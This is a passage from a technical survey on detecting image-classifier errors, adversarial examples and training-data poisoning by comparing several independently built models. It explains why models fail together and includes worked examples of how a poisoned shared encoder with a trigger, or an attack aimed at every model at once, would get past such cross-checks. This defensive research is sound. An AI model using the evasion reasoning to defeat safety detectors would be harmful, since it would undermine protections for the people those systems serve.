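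The actual miss rates are lower than the limits in the table, because two wrong models sometimes give different labels. Indirect evidence suggests that this happens more often when the models differ more. When both models were wrong, averaging their outputs gave the right label on 1.3% of images for two ResNet-50s, 3.0% for a pair with different architectures, and 6.8% for ResNet-50 with CLIP-S. Averaging can correct such an error only if the two wrong labels differ, because a label that both models rank first stays first after averaging. These percentages are therefore only lower bounds on how often the wrong labels differ.

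In these results, models built by more different methods fail together less often. If errors were independent, both models in each pair would be wrong on about 6% of images. Two ResNet-50s exceed that rate by 13.9 percentage points, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 by 11.2, and ResNet-50 and ALIGN-ZS by 6.8. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the covariance for the most different pair is about half the variance for a single method. Changing only the architecture removes at most about a fifth of the excess. These are single pairs, so averages over many seeds might differ somewhat.

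### Useful in an average, poor as a check

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also combined ResNet-50 with a zero-shot CLIP model that was right on only 63.3% of images, and accuracy rose by at least 1.5 points. However, the same CLIP model would be almost useless for checking ResNet-50's answers. It is guaranteed to catch 29% of the errors, but it would also raise false alarms on 26% of the correct answers.

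The problem is worse when the primary model is much better than the checking model. MPL, the most accurate model in the study, was right on 90.2% of images and had an error inconsistency of 17.4% with ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is right on only 17% of the images MPL gets wrong, and wrong on 17% of the images MPL gets right. With MPL as the primary model, alarms based on disagreement between the two would therefore be no better than random, apart from cases where both are wrong in different ways. A defender with a strong primary model needs a checking model of similar strength.

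Differently trained models have another advantage after an alarm. ResNet-50 did better on natural subjects and CLIP-S on things made by people, and each tended to be more confident on the images that it alone got right. Two ResNet-50s showed no such pattern. Changing the architecture produced some of this specialisation, but not in particular classes.

When exactly one model was right, the combined output was also right in roughly three fifths of cases for two ResNet-50s and four fifths for ResNet-50 with ALIGN-ZS, judging by the accuracies in the first table. A machine that cannot wait for a person could therefore fall back on the more confident answer. The models' confidence scores must first be comparable, so Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues rescaled each model's scores.

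They also tested whether the models had learned different features. They combined the internal outputs of two networks, ranked them by how little they duplicated one another, and trained a simple classifier on the top-ranked ones. With two ResNet-50s, the classifier needed 2,304 of these outputs to reach 76% accuracy. It needed 1,392 when the two networks had different architectures, and 512 when they were trained on different data. This supports the view that training methods affect which features a network learns from an image, as well as where its decision boundaries lie.

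### A detector trained on two models' outputs

Several researchers have built detectors from separately trained models and measured the detectors' alarms directly. Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues did this in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018). They argued that copies made by dropout share most of their structure, so an attack affects them similarly, and that two different architectures should produce a larger mismatch.

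For CIFAR-10, the detector uses two trained models, VGG16 and ResNet50, which classified 92.5% and 92.0% of test images correctly. It passes both models' probabilities for the ten classes, 20 numbers in total, to a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. The support vector machine learns to separate attacked from ordinary images, so the defender does not have to choose a rule for comparing the models, but it needs examples of attacks to learn from.

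To make those examples, they chose one of the two models at random for each attacked image and increased the distortion until that model made an error. None of the attacks targeted both models. About half of the resulting images were attacks, so the published accuracies and detection rates imply approximate false-alarm rates:

false-alarm rate ≈ 1 + detection rate − 2 × accuracy

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Detected | False alarms (estimated) |
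|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93% | 7% |
| Iterative FGSM | 94% | 8% |
| JSMA | 97% | 11% |
| DeepFool | 91% | 9% |

The results were similar on MNIST, where Monteiro and colleagues paired a convolutional network with a simpler, fully connected one. The detector also recognised images that were misclassified because of blur or noise. It often stayed accurate when trained on one attack and tested on another, and DeepFool was the best attack to train on for CIFAR-10. Detectors trained only on blurred or noisy images did less well on other attacks.

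These rates are probably optimistic. The test images came from the collection on which the two classifiers had been trained, and the classifiers are likely to be right and to agree more often on those images than on new ones. The test also used equal numbers of attacks and ordinary images, which is unrealistic. If one image in a thousand is an attack, a 9% false-alarm rate means about 100 false alarms for each DeepFool image caught.

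The detector also may not catch mistakes that a classifier makes without an attack. Monteiro and colleagues labelled an image as ordinary even if a classifier had misread it before any attack, so the detector was trained to accept such images. Comparing the models' predicted labels directly would flag these images whenever the models disagreed.

The second model's contribution is also unclear. Attacks that stop as soon as they succeed leave an image close to the decision boundary, where the attacked model's confidence is low. The support vector machine could learn to detect this from one model's probabilities alone. Repeating the test with only one model's outputs would show how much the second model adds.

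### Simple models that imitate the primary one

Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, replaced the second neural network with much simpler methods, including decision trees, logistic regression, support vector machines and k-nearest neighbours, which labels an image according to the most similar stored examples. They trained these surrogates to reproduce the primary network's answers, hoping that small changes designed to fool a neural network would affect the surrogates differently.

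They tried three alarm rules. The label rule compares the two answers, and the distance rule adds up the differences in probability across the classes and applies a threshold. The confidence rule raises an alarm when the surrogate is unsure, whatever its answer. Where a rule had a threshold, they aimed for alarms on 5% of unaltered training images. They usually combined two or more surrogates, and tested the result on 23 variants of seven attacks:

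| Dataset | Label rule: detected / false alarms | Distance rule: detected / false alarms | Confidence rule: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 91.4% / 2.5% | 92.0% / 4.8% | 89.1% / 4.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.9% / 6.5% | 97.9% / 5.6% | 97.8% / 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 75.5% / 4.1% | 87.9% / 5.9% | 82.3% / 7.3% |

Here a false alarm means an alarm on any unaltered image, including the few that the primary network gets wrong.

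Combining the label and confidence rules worked best on CIFAR-10, with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. The detection rate was probably 93.26%, the value implied by both summary scores calculated from it. The 98.26% in the published table is probably a misprint.

The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the distance rule caught practically every FGSM and Projected Gradient Descent image but only 68% of those from C&W and DeepFool, which make smaller changes. The near-perfect rates apply to heavily altered images, because the first two attacks could change each pixel by 10% to 30% of the full brightness range, whereas Gao and colleagues used 3% and 5% on traffic signs.

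With the label rule, the detector caught as little as 20% of Projected Gradient Descent images on CIFAR-10. The surrogates used simple methods that are too inaccurate on raw colour photographs, so Feldsar and colleagues gave them the primary network's internal outputs instead. This meant the surrogates were not fully separate from the primary network. A strong attack corrupts those outputs, so the surrogates tend to give the same wrong label. The distance rule still worked because the probabilities differed even when the labels matched.

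Surrogates are also unsuitable for catching ordinary mistakes. They are trained to reproduce the primary network's answers, right or wrong, so a perfect surrogate would copy every mistake and never raise an alarm. To catch these mistakes, a defender should train the checking model on the correct labels.

### N-version machine learning

In 2019 Fumio Machida of the University of Tsukuba applied N-version programming to machine learning. His approach can vary the inputs as well as the models, for example by giving each model a picture from a different camera. Much of the work that followed combines the models' answers into one output instead of raising an alarm.

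The traffic-sign system of Gao and colleagues weights each model's vote in inverse proportion to the model's risk. To calculate that risk, they scored each confusion between signs as 0, 1 or 10 according to its danger, multiplied the score by how often the model made that confusion, and added up the results. AlexNet received 12.6% of the total weight, VGG16 30.1% and EfficientNetB0 57.3%.

If the models vote with labels, EfficientNetB0 determines every result because it has more than half the weight, so the other two models have no effect. In two of the three tests on unaltered signs, weighted voting had exactly the same accuracy and numbers of dangerous and minor errors as EfficientNetB0 alone.

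Applying the weights to the models' probabilities avoids this, because a confident minority can then outweigh an unsure EfficientNetB0. The system made 11 errors of the most dangerous grade on 6,315 signs, against 17 for EfficientNetB0 alone. In a second test, on a different random half of the same signs, it made 14 against 16. In a third, on another collection of signs, neither made any. The gain is plausible but too small to be certain.

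Weighted probabilities gave 62.2% accuracy and 48 dangerous errors under Projected Gradient Descent at the 3% limit. A majority vote was almost as accurate, at 61.7%, but made 338 dangerous errors. Many of these probably came from its rule of using AlexNet's answer when all three labels differed. A disagreement detector would have raised an alarm on every such sign. With either voting method, the system misread more than a third of the signs, so it would need to be able to stop even with better weights.

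### Comparing boxes instead of labels

Disagreement is harder to define when a model must find several objects in one image. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Two detectors may return different numbers of boxes in different orders, so the system must first decide which boxes mark the same object.

The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Nagao and Machida treat boxes of the same class as a match when their IoU is at least 0.5. Suppose two detectors draw boxes of 10 by 10 pixels around a pedestrian, one 3 pixels to the right of the other. The shared area is 70 and the total area 130, so the IoU is 0.54 and the boxes match. If the shift is 4 pixels, the IoU is 60 / 140, or 0.43, and the detectors count as disagreeing even though both found the pedestrian. The number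 of alarms therefore depends on this cut-off as well as on the models.

Requiring two detectors to agree on every object in an image is too strict. If they agree about each object 95% of the time and an image contains ten objects, they agree on all ten in only 60% of images. On busy streets, most alarms might then be about unimportant objects, such as distant parked cars.

The coverage and certainty measures for classifiers have the same problem, because one overlooked object makes the whole image count as an error. Nagao and Machida's versions, Cov_OD and Cer_OD, count objects. For each image they collect every real object and every false detection from any detector. A detector is wrong about an item if it overlooked a real object or reported a false one. Then:

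Cov_OD = 1 − average share of items about which all detectors are wrong

Cer_OD = 1 − average share of items about which at least one detector is wrong

Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Cov_OD is 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3, whereas both whole-image measures are zero.

For two detectors, Cov_OD minus Cer_OD is the share of items about which exactly one is right, which is error inconsistency again. The coincident failure rate is 1 − Cov_OD. Nagao and Machida tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. Four of the pairs show the range:

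| Pair | Both wrong | Exactly one right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 8.7% | 76.8% |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 15.3% | 12.2% | 72.5% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 17.9% | 72.6% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 25.1% | 67.8% |

YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n belong to the same family, while RT-DETR is a transformer. Nagao and Machida conclude that pairs with different architectures cover more of each other's errors. That holds for the best pairs, but SSD, which is not a YOLO model, fails together with YOLOv8n slightly more often than YOLOv11n does. Engineers cannot tell from the architectures alone which pair will work, so they have to measure how often the models fail together.

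Coincident failures are especially harmful in object detection because two detectors that both overlook a pedestrian agree, so the system receives no warning. If most shared errors are overlooked objects, cross-checking fails to catch nearly all of them. The FCOS and SSD pair has half the coincident failure rate of the two YOLO models, which would then be a substantial benefit. However, it also has nearly three times as many items on which exactly one detector is right. The more accurate the primary detector is relative to the checking one, the more of these disagreements are false alarms.

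The same experiment compared adding a second model with adding more cameras. YOLOv8n alone was right about 80.6% of items. Adding RT-DETR on the same picture raised Cov_OD to 90.4%, about the same as adding pictures from four more cameras mounted within 60 centimetres of the first (90.3%). All the images came from one simulated town, so the comparison may differ on real roads, where dirt on a lens affects every model that uses that camera.

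### The cost of a second model

Training a checking model of the same size roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and the new architecture also needs its own search for good hyperparameters. Running both models doubles the computation for every input. The delay also doubles if one processor runs the models in turn, but barely changes if two processors run them at the same time. Each additional model of the same size adds the same amount again.

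Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation, but their detector needs only two predictions per image, where earlier detectors based on dropout needed many. Mutants take less computation to create than a separate model, but they also need dozens of runs per image, which favours the separate model in any system that processes millions of images. Surrogates that use the primary network's internal outputs need even less computation, because the primary network has already done most of it.

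False alarms can cost more than the computation. With ResNet-50 as the primary model and ALIGN-ZS as the check, between 23% and 36% of all ImageNet photographs would raise an alarm, depending on how often the two models give the same wrong answer. If a person has to look at each one, paying the reviewers will soon cost more than the second model.

Instead of training a new model, a defender can download a public one that uses the same labels or can be adapted to them. Public models vary widely in architecture but much less in training data. Of the 82 models that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared, 70 were trained on the same ImageNet photographs as the base model.

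## Models trained on different data

Two models trained on the same photographs learn from the same mislabelled signs, even if one is a convolutional network and the other a transformer. A checking model trained without those labels may classify the signs correctly. Training data also made the clearest difference among the ImageNet models that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared.

"Different data" can mean four things, and each leaves the models with something in common:

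| How the data differ | What the models still share |
|---|---|
| Random resamples of one set (bagging) | Many of the same images, and every widespread labelling error |
| Disjoint parts of one set | The source of the images, the labelling rules and the gaps in coverage |
| Separately collected sets | Gaps and habits common to both collections, and often the software that prepares the inputs |
| Extra unlabelled images on which the models learn to disagree | All the labelled training images |

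In all four cases, the models may also start from the same pretrained model, a network that was trained on other data and that the defender adapts to the task. If so, they share its faults.

### Random resamples of one set

Bagging gives each model its own random sample of the training set. The defender draws N times from a set of N images, putting each image back before the next draw, so some images appear several times and others never. The chance that a particular image never appears is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N. Each model therefore trains on about 63% of the distinct images.

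Suppose one sign in the set has a wrong label. There is a 40% chance that both the primary and the checking model are trained on it, and a 23% chance that only the primary model is. In the second case, the checking model might expose the error. But if 200 faded "20" signs are labelled "70", each model is trained on about 126 of them, and both will probably learn the same mistake.

Bagging works well for decision trees but has a poor record with neural networks. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) found that bagged ensembles improved less over a single model than ensembles whose members saw all the data and differed in their random starting weights. The researchers then trained networks on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images, about 63% of the set. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the missing images caused most of the drop, rather than the repeated ones. *Simple and Scalable Predictive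 Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) also found that bagging made results worse, and that random starting weights and a random order of training images gave enough variety.

Missing images don't seem to be the only problem with bagging. *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* (Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran, 2020) adjusted for them and still found no benefit over simpler baselines, probably because resampling mostly moves the decision boundaries a little, as a new seed already does. Bagged ensembles again did worse in every experiment in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024).

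*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) objects that Nixon and colleagues tested only small ensembles on tasks with little label noise, and that resampling can help when some inputs are much noisier than others. The objection may matter for a task such as predicting prices, but it matters less for traffic signs, where nearly every image has one clear label.

These studies mostly evaluated the ensembles' combined predictions, so they do not give miss rates for a detector. But they suggest that a bagged checking model will be less accurate than one trained on all the images with a new seed. The lower accuracy will tend to cause more false alarms, and there is little reason to expect the bagged model to catch many more errors.

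### Disagreement inside a forest of decision trees

*When a Tree Falls* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2016) shows what kind of variety can help, although the system it studies is not neural. That system, PDFrate, detects malicious PDF files. It extracts 202 features from each file, such as the number of JavaScript objects, and passes them to a random forest of about a thousand decision trees. Each tree learns from a random subset of the files and considers only a random subset of the features at each branch. Smutz and Stavrou replaced the majority vote with three outcomes. A file is classed as harmless if fewer than a quarter of the trees vote "malicious", as malicious if more than three quarters do, and as "uncertain" otherwise.

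The better of two forests labelled only 0.46% of 99,727 harmless files from a real network as "uncertain". It also recognised all 273 malicious files in the same traffic.

They then tested malicious files with decoy elements that make them look harmless to the feature extractor. In the hardest test, the attacker knew the features, the training files and the type of classifier. A majority vote would have passed 95 of the 100 attacks as harmless. With "uncertain" as a third outcome, 62 of those 95 were labelled uncertain and 33 still passed.

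Smutz and Stavrou tested which kind of variety was useful by building ensembles of 100 support vector machines and attacking them with files designed to fool a single support vector machine. When the members differed only in their training files, the ensemble flagged none of the attacks, whatever share of the files each member was trained on. When each member was trained on all the files but only a tenth of the features, the ensemble flagged at least 92 of 100 attacks and gave no clear result on 7 of 100 harmless files. Members with different features are harder to fool together because the attacker has to disguise more of the file.

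Smutz and Stavrou warn that their training files may have been too similar for resampling to help, but their result agrees with the work on neural networks. In a traffic-sign system, the closest equivalent to using different features would be to give each model a different view of the sign, for example from another camera.

### Separately collected sets

PDFrate also offers a rare comparison of models trained on separately collected data. One forest learned from Contagio, a public collection of 10,000 files, and the other from more than 100,000 files that researchers at George Mason University had gathered. Smutz and Stavrou tested both on harmless PDFs in which other researchers had hidden malicious content:

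| Hidden content | Contagio forest: passed as harmless | University forest: passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Executable program | 77 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| JavaScript | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| A second, malicious PDF | 93 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

Comparing the Contagio forest, as the primary model, with the University forest, as the check, would have flagged every successful attack in the first two rows. The University forest had over ten times as much data, so its success may be due more to the amount of data than to the data coming from a separate source.

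The third attack fooled both forests because they used the same feature extractor, which does not decompress the part of the file where the second PDF is hidden. Both forests must have classified at least 74 of the 100 files as harmless. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden PDF and tested it directly, 97.6% of the trees in one forest and 100% in the other voted "malicious", so both training sets had been sufficient for the forests to recognise the attack.

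Image classifiers trained on different data can still share components, such as a program that shrinks every camera image before the models receive it. Separately collected datasets can also have the same gaps. If two teams photograph signs only on dry summer days, neither team's model will be trained on images of snow-covered signs.

It is also hard to verify that two datasets are separate, even when they have different names. Two companies may buy labels from the same contractor or copy images from the same websites. A defender should look for images that appear in both datasets and ask how each one was labeled.

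### Disjoint parts and poisoned data

Splitting one training set into parts that share no images can limit the influence of any single image, which is useful against an attacker who has poisoned a few. It does not remove the set's systematic errors. If 200 of its signs have the same wrong label, a random split into five parts puts about 40 of them in each.

Levine and Feizi (2020) turned this into a guarantee in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They assign each training image to one of k parts by adding up its pixel values, dividing by k and using the remainder as the part number. An image's part depends only on its own pixels, so adding a new image can't move any other image to a different part. They then train one model on each part and predict the label with the most votes.

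Inserting or removing one image changes one part and therefore at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of insertions and removals that the result is certain to survive is:

r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. A 4–1 vote survives one poisoned image, because the worst possible result is 3–2. A second poisoned image in another part could make it 2–3.

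Altering a training image can count as two changes, because the original is removed from one part and the altered version may be assigned to another. A 4–1 vote is therefore not guaranteed to hold if a single image is altered. Changing only the label counts as one change, because the image's part depends on its pixels.

The same reasoning gives a stronger guarantee for a disagreement detector. Suppose all k models would label an input correctly if the training data were clean, and the detector raises an alarm unless they all agree. If the attacker poisons fewer than k parts, at least one model is unchanged and still gives the right label, so the models can't all agree on a wrong one. To get a wrong label past the detector, the attacker must poison all k parts, which takes at least k inserted images, or half as many altered images if each alteration affects two parts.

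The weakness of this rule is that a single poisoned image may be enough to make one model disagree and cause false alarms. The defender can tolerate some disagreement instead. With five models that would all be right on clean data, the choices are:

| Votes needed to accept a label | Parts to poison for a miss | Parts to poison to block the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
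| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

A car that can slow down safely might use the first rule, while a system that must always answer would need the third. The attacker needs to poison fewer parts if some of the models were already wrong. For example, if one model already gives the attacker's chosen label, the attacker has one part fewer to poison.

The defender can also keep a primary model trained on all the data and use the k models only as checks. One poisoned image could corrupt the primary model, but its error would go undetected only if every checking model gave the same wrong label.

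### What the guarantee assumes

The parts of the training data must be disjoint, and training must be reproducible. If training twice on the same part could give two different models, a model might change when an image in another part is poisoned. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images in each part before training and fix the random seed.

Data can leak between the parts in less obvious ways. Image classifiers usually rescale pixel values by the average and spread of the training set. Levine and Feizi started from published code that calculated these two numbers from the whole set, even when it trained on a small part of it. One poisoned image would have slightly changed the inputs of every model, so Levine and Feizi recalculated the numbers for each part. A defender who tunes the learning rate on the whole set creates a similar leak.

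The guarantee also depends on the number of poisoned images, not on how well the attacker hides them. An attacker who supplies 1% of a set of 39,209 traffic-sign images controls about 392 of them, enough to put several in each of 50 parts.

### The accuracy lost by splitting

More parts can survive more poisoned images, but each model has less to learn from. In the results of Levine and Feizi below, the last column gives the number of inserted or removed images at which half of the test images still have a right label that is certain to survive:

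| Training set | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

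The vote recovers much of the accuracy that the single models lose, but far from all of it on photographs. For comparison, the GoogLeNet that Wang and colleagues mutated was right on 90.5% of CIFAR-10 images, though it also had a different architecture. Splitting the training data into too many parts even weakens the protection. On traffic signs, going from 50 to 100 parts cut the number of changes the vote could withstand from 20 to 4, because the weaker models no longer gave the right label a large lead.

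The loss of accuracy matters even more for a detector. Suppose a primary model trained on all the traffic signs is right 97% of the time. A checking model that is right 73.9% of the time must disagree with at least 24% of the primary model's right answers. Checking against the vote of all 50 models lowers that minimum to 8%, which would still interrupt a car often. Splitting the data into five parts instead of 50 would give each model ten times as many images, so a detector that needs only a few models can avoid most of this loss.

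To get more protection from the same data, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each image to train several models, in a fixed pattern that improves the guarantee when the models vote. But this reuse weakens a detector that requires every model to agree. If each image is used to train three models, an attacker may need only a third as many poisoned images to reach them all.

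Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data may be hard to improve on as a defence against poisoning. If a model needs n images to classify well, a set of N images can be split into at most N/n parts large enough to train a good model, so the vote can tolerate at most about N/(2n) poisoned images. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true and the models learn from as few images as possible, no defence can beat this kind of vote by more than a constant factor. If so, the most promising way to tolerate more poisoned images is to find models that learn from fewer examples.

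### A shared pretrained model

Starting from a pretrained model is the usual way to learn from few examples, and it recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. In a second version of their method, Levine and Feizi first used SimCLR to train one network on all the images without labels. For each of the 50 parts, they then trained only a simple final classifier on the network's features. On traffic signs, the accuracy of a single model rose from 73.9% to 96.4%, and the accuracy of the vote rose from 89.2% to 97.1%.

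Sharing a network narrows the guarantee to attackers who change only labels. The shared network is trained without labels, so a false label still affects only one part. But an altered image can change the shared features, and therefore all 50 models.

A pretrained model from outside can break the guarantee completely. Suppose five classifiers use the same downloaded encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features. Each classifier has its own final layer, trained on its own clean and disjoint set of signs. The label from classifier i is:

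fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(E(x))

E is the shared encoder and hᵢ the final layer of classifier i. Now suppose that whoever trained the encoder tampered with it, so that any sign with a small yellow square gets the features of an ordinary "speed limit 120" sign:

E(stop sign with square) = E("120" sign)

Each final layer has correctly learned that those features mean "120". All five classifiers therefore classify a stop sign with the square as "120", and a hundred classifiers trained on a hundred parts would do the same. Because the vote is unanimous, there is no alarm, even though the attacker did not change any image in the five parts.

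*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that partition defences stop a backdoor only if the attacker cannot make the trigger work without poisoning the training data. This example violates that condition. To meet it, the defender would have to count the encoder's training data as part of every model's training data, and the parts would no longer be disjoint.

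Pretrained models that nobody has tampered with also cause shared errors. If an encoder gives a dirty "20" and a dirty "70" the same features, no final layer can distinguish them. Retraining the whole network rather than only the final layer on each part may restore some of the lost detail or weaken a backdoor, but the partition guarantee doesn't ensure either.

Recent evidence suggests that small additions to a shared network produce little variety. BatchEnsemble saves memory by building each member of an ensemble from one shared network plus a small learned adjustment to its weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) found that it was close to a single model in accuracy and in recognising unfamiliar images, and did worse than separately trained networks. On MNIST, its members behaved almost identically. The members were all trained on the same data,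 so this is only indirect evidence about classifiers trained on separate parts of the data.

A defender who needs the guarantee has to train each model from scratch on its own part of the training data. A defender who mainly wants to catch ordinary mistakes can use a different pretrained model for each classifier, after checking that the models were not all pretrained on the same collection of web images.

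### Training models to disagree

The fourth approach trains the models to give different answers on additional images. These images don't need correct labels, so they are easy to collect or generate.

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, made them by adding random noise to the training images. They trained five networks together to minimise:

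loss = average classification loss on clean images + λ × average agreement on noisy images

The agreement of two models on an image is Σ p_f(k) × p_g(k), the same quantity that CAPA averages over inputs. With two classes, it is 0.82 when both models assign 90% probability to the same class and 0.18 when they assign 90% to opposite classes. λ is the weight given to disagreement on noisy images relative to accuracy on clean ones.

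Each network ranks the possible labels, with 0 for the most likely, 1 for the next and so on. The detector adds up the five ranks for each label and raises an alarm if the lowest total exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 99.8% of FGSM images, 68.1% of C&W images and 42.6% of DeepFool images. It also flagged 4.6% of clean images. The ensemble classified only 81.6% of clean images correctly.

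The main problem is that the networks learned to give different outputs for noisy images. The detector raised an alarm on 39.2% of CIFAR-10 images with harmless random noise, although the ensemble classified 76.9% of the noisy images correctly. In a car, a grainy camera image at dusk might cause an alarm even if the sign was readable.

Detection also fell when the attack was designed to make the models agree as well as err. With a multi-step version of FGSM, it dropped from 48.8% to 27.1% on CIFAR-10. Because the attack had to balance the two aims, the ensemble classified more images correctly, but the share of wrong answers that went undetected still rose from about 55% to 67%.

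Two methods from 2022 use disagreement to find different rules that fit the same training data. Suppose every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can then label the training photographs perfectly by looking only at the background, but it will fail on a cow in the desert. A second network trained on the same photographs will probably learn the same rule because it is the easiest to find.

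Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose D-BAT. It trains a first model f as usual, then trains a second model g to fit the same labelled images while disagreeing with f on unlabelled ones. For two classes, 0 and 1, the penalty on each unlabelled image is:

−log[p_f(0) × p_g(1) + p_f(1) × p_g(0)]

The sum in brackets is the chance that the models would disagree if each drew a label at random from its own predicted probabilities. The penalty is 1.7 if both models give the same class a probability of 90%, and 0.2 if they give opposite classes 90%.

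Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in the training data, the first model, f, uses only colour, and the unlabelled data contain the combinations missing from training. The second model, g, must then use shape to fit the labels and disagree with f on those combinations. They also tested D-BAT on handwritten digits whose colour matched their label in training but not in testing. An ordinary network was right 12.3% of the time, and the better of the two D-BAT models was right 90.2% of the time.

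The gains were smaller on realistic images. For tumour detection in tissue from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% with images from another one. Accuracy did not clearly improve on photographs of household objects. These figures measure the accuracy of the better model, not the quality of warnings. The closest test of warnings used four networks trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and then shown unfamiliar images. Ordinary ensembles often gave one class a probability above 90%, while the D-BAT ensemble's highest probability was usually below 70%.

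A model can also disagree with another without learning anything useful. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that a model could reverse all of another's answers on the unlabelled images and still rely on the same features. Their method, DivDis, instead makes the two models' answers statistically independent by minimising their mutual information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about the other. Opposite answers score as badly as identical ones, because in both cases one model's answers can be predicted from the other's.

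DivDis was tested on photographs of birds. In the training set, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 82.4% with DivDis and 34.8% with an ordinary ensemble. DivDis trains two models and picks the better one using a few labelled examples, 16 in most of the experiments, chosen where the models disagree most. Both models share one encoder, so neither can use a detail that the encoder discards.

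How well such a pair detects errors depends on which model is primary. Suppose one model has learned to recognise the bird and the other the background, and they disagree on every bird in an unusual place. The alarms occur on the same photographs whichever model is primary, but they are all correct if it is the background model and all false if it is the bird model.

The choice of unlabelled images is also critical. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that g can take a new shortcut if those images are easy to tell apart from the training set. If the unlabelled images all show roads at night, g can copy f by day and contradict it at night. It would then catch none of f's errors by day and raise an alarm on nearly every sign at night.

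Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested how much the mix of unlabelled images matters in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. D-BAT worked best when the shortcut gave the wrong label on every unlabelled image, and DivDis when it was wrong on half of them. Away from the best mix, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best architecture or pretrained model lowered it by up to 20 points, and training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement. A defender usually doesn't know what the shortcut is or how often it fails on unlabelled images, so they need a few hundred labelled images from the place where the system will run to check whether the forced disagreement falls on errors.

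## Attackers who aim at every model at once

A low rate of coincident failures on test images is weak evidence of safety under attack, because an attacker chooses the inputs. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) raises the same objection to the usual measures of ensemble diversity, which assume that inputs are drawn at random from the same source.

The argument that cross-checking protects against adversarial inputs has three premises:

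1. An adversarial input made for one model rarely fools the other.
2. The attacker does not know the other model.
3. No small change to the input makes both models give the same wrong answer.

An attacker who can't target the checking model has to craft an input against the primary model alone and hope that it fools both. Low transfer between the models is then enough to protect the system. An attacker who has both models can target them together, so low transfer no longer helps, and the system is safe only if no small change fools both models in the same way.

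### What the attacker knows

*Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2022) describes two extremes of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker has the primary model but does not know that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker has both models and every setting of the detector.

Many real attackers would fall in between. Some may have neither model but can send images to the system and see its answers, while others may train a substitute on similar data and attack that. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs inputs to pass it, with or without full access to the models. Many published detectors, including the 2018 mutation detector, have good results only against attackers who were not trying to pass them.

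### Two kinds of transfer

*TRS* (2021), a study of why attacks transfer and how training can reduce transfer, defines two kinds of transfer. Both start from an image that two models classify correctly. In any-error transfer, the altered image makes both models wrong, whatever labels they give. In same-error transfer, the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance and both models give the altered image that label.

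Two different wrong labels still raise an alarm, so an attack passes a detector that compares labels only if the wrong labels match.

The miss rate under attack has the same two parts as the miss rate on ordinary inputs. Let t be the share of successful attacks on the primary model that also make the checking model wrong, and s the share of those on which the wrong labels match:

miss rate under attack = t × s

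Any-error transfer measures t, which is an upper limit on the miss rate. Same-error transfer measures the miss rate itself, provided that the attack always works on the primary model. An attacker who only wants an error does not control s, whereas one who picks a label in advance pushes both models towards the same mistake.

### Transfer between transformers and convolutional networks

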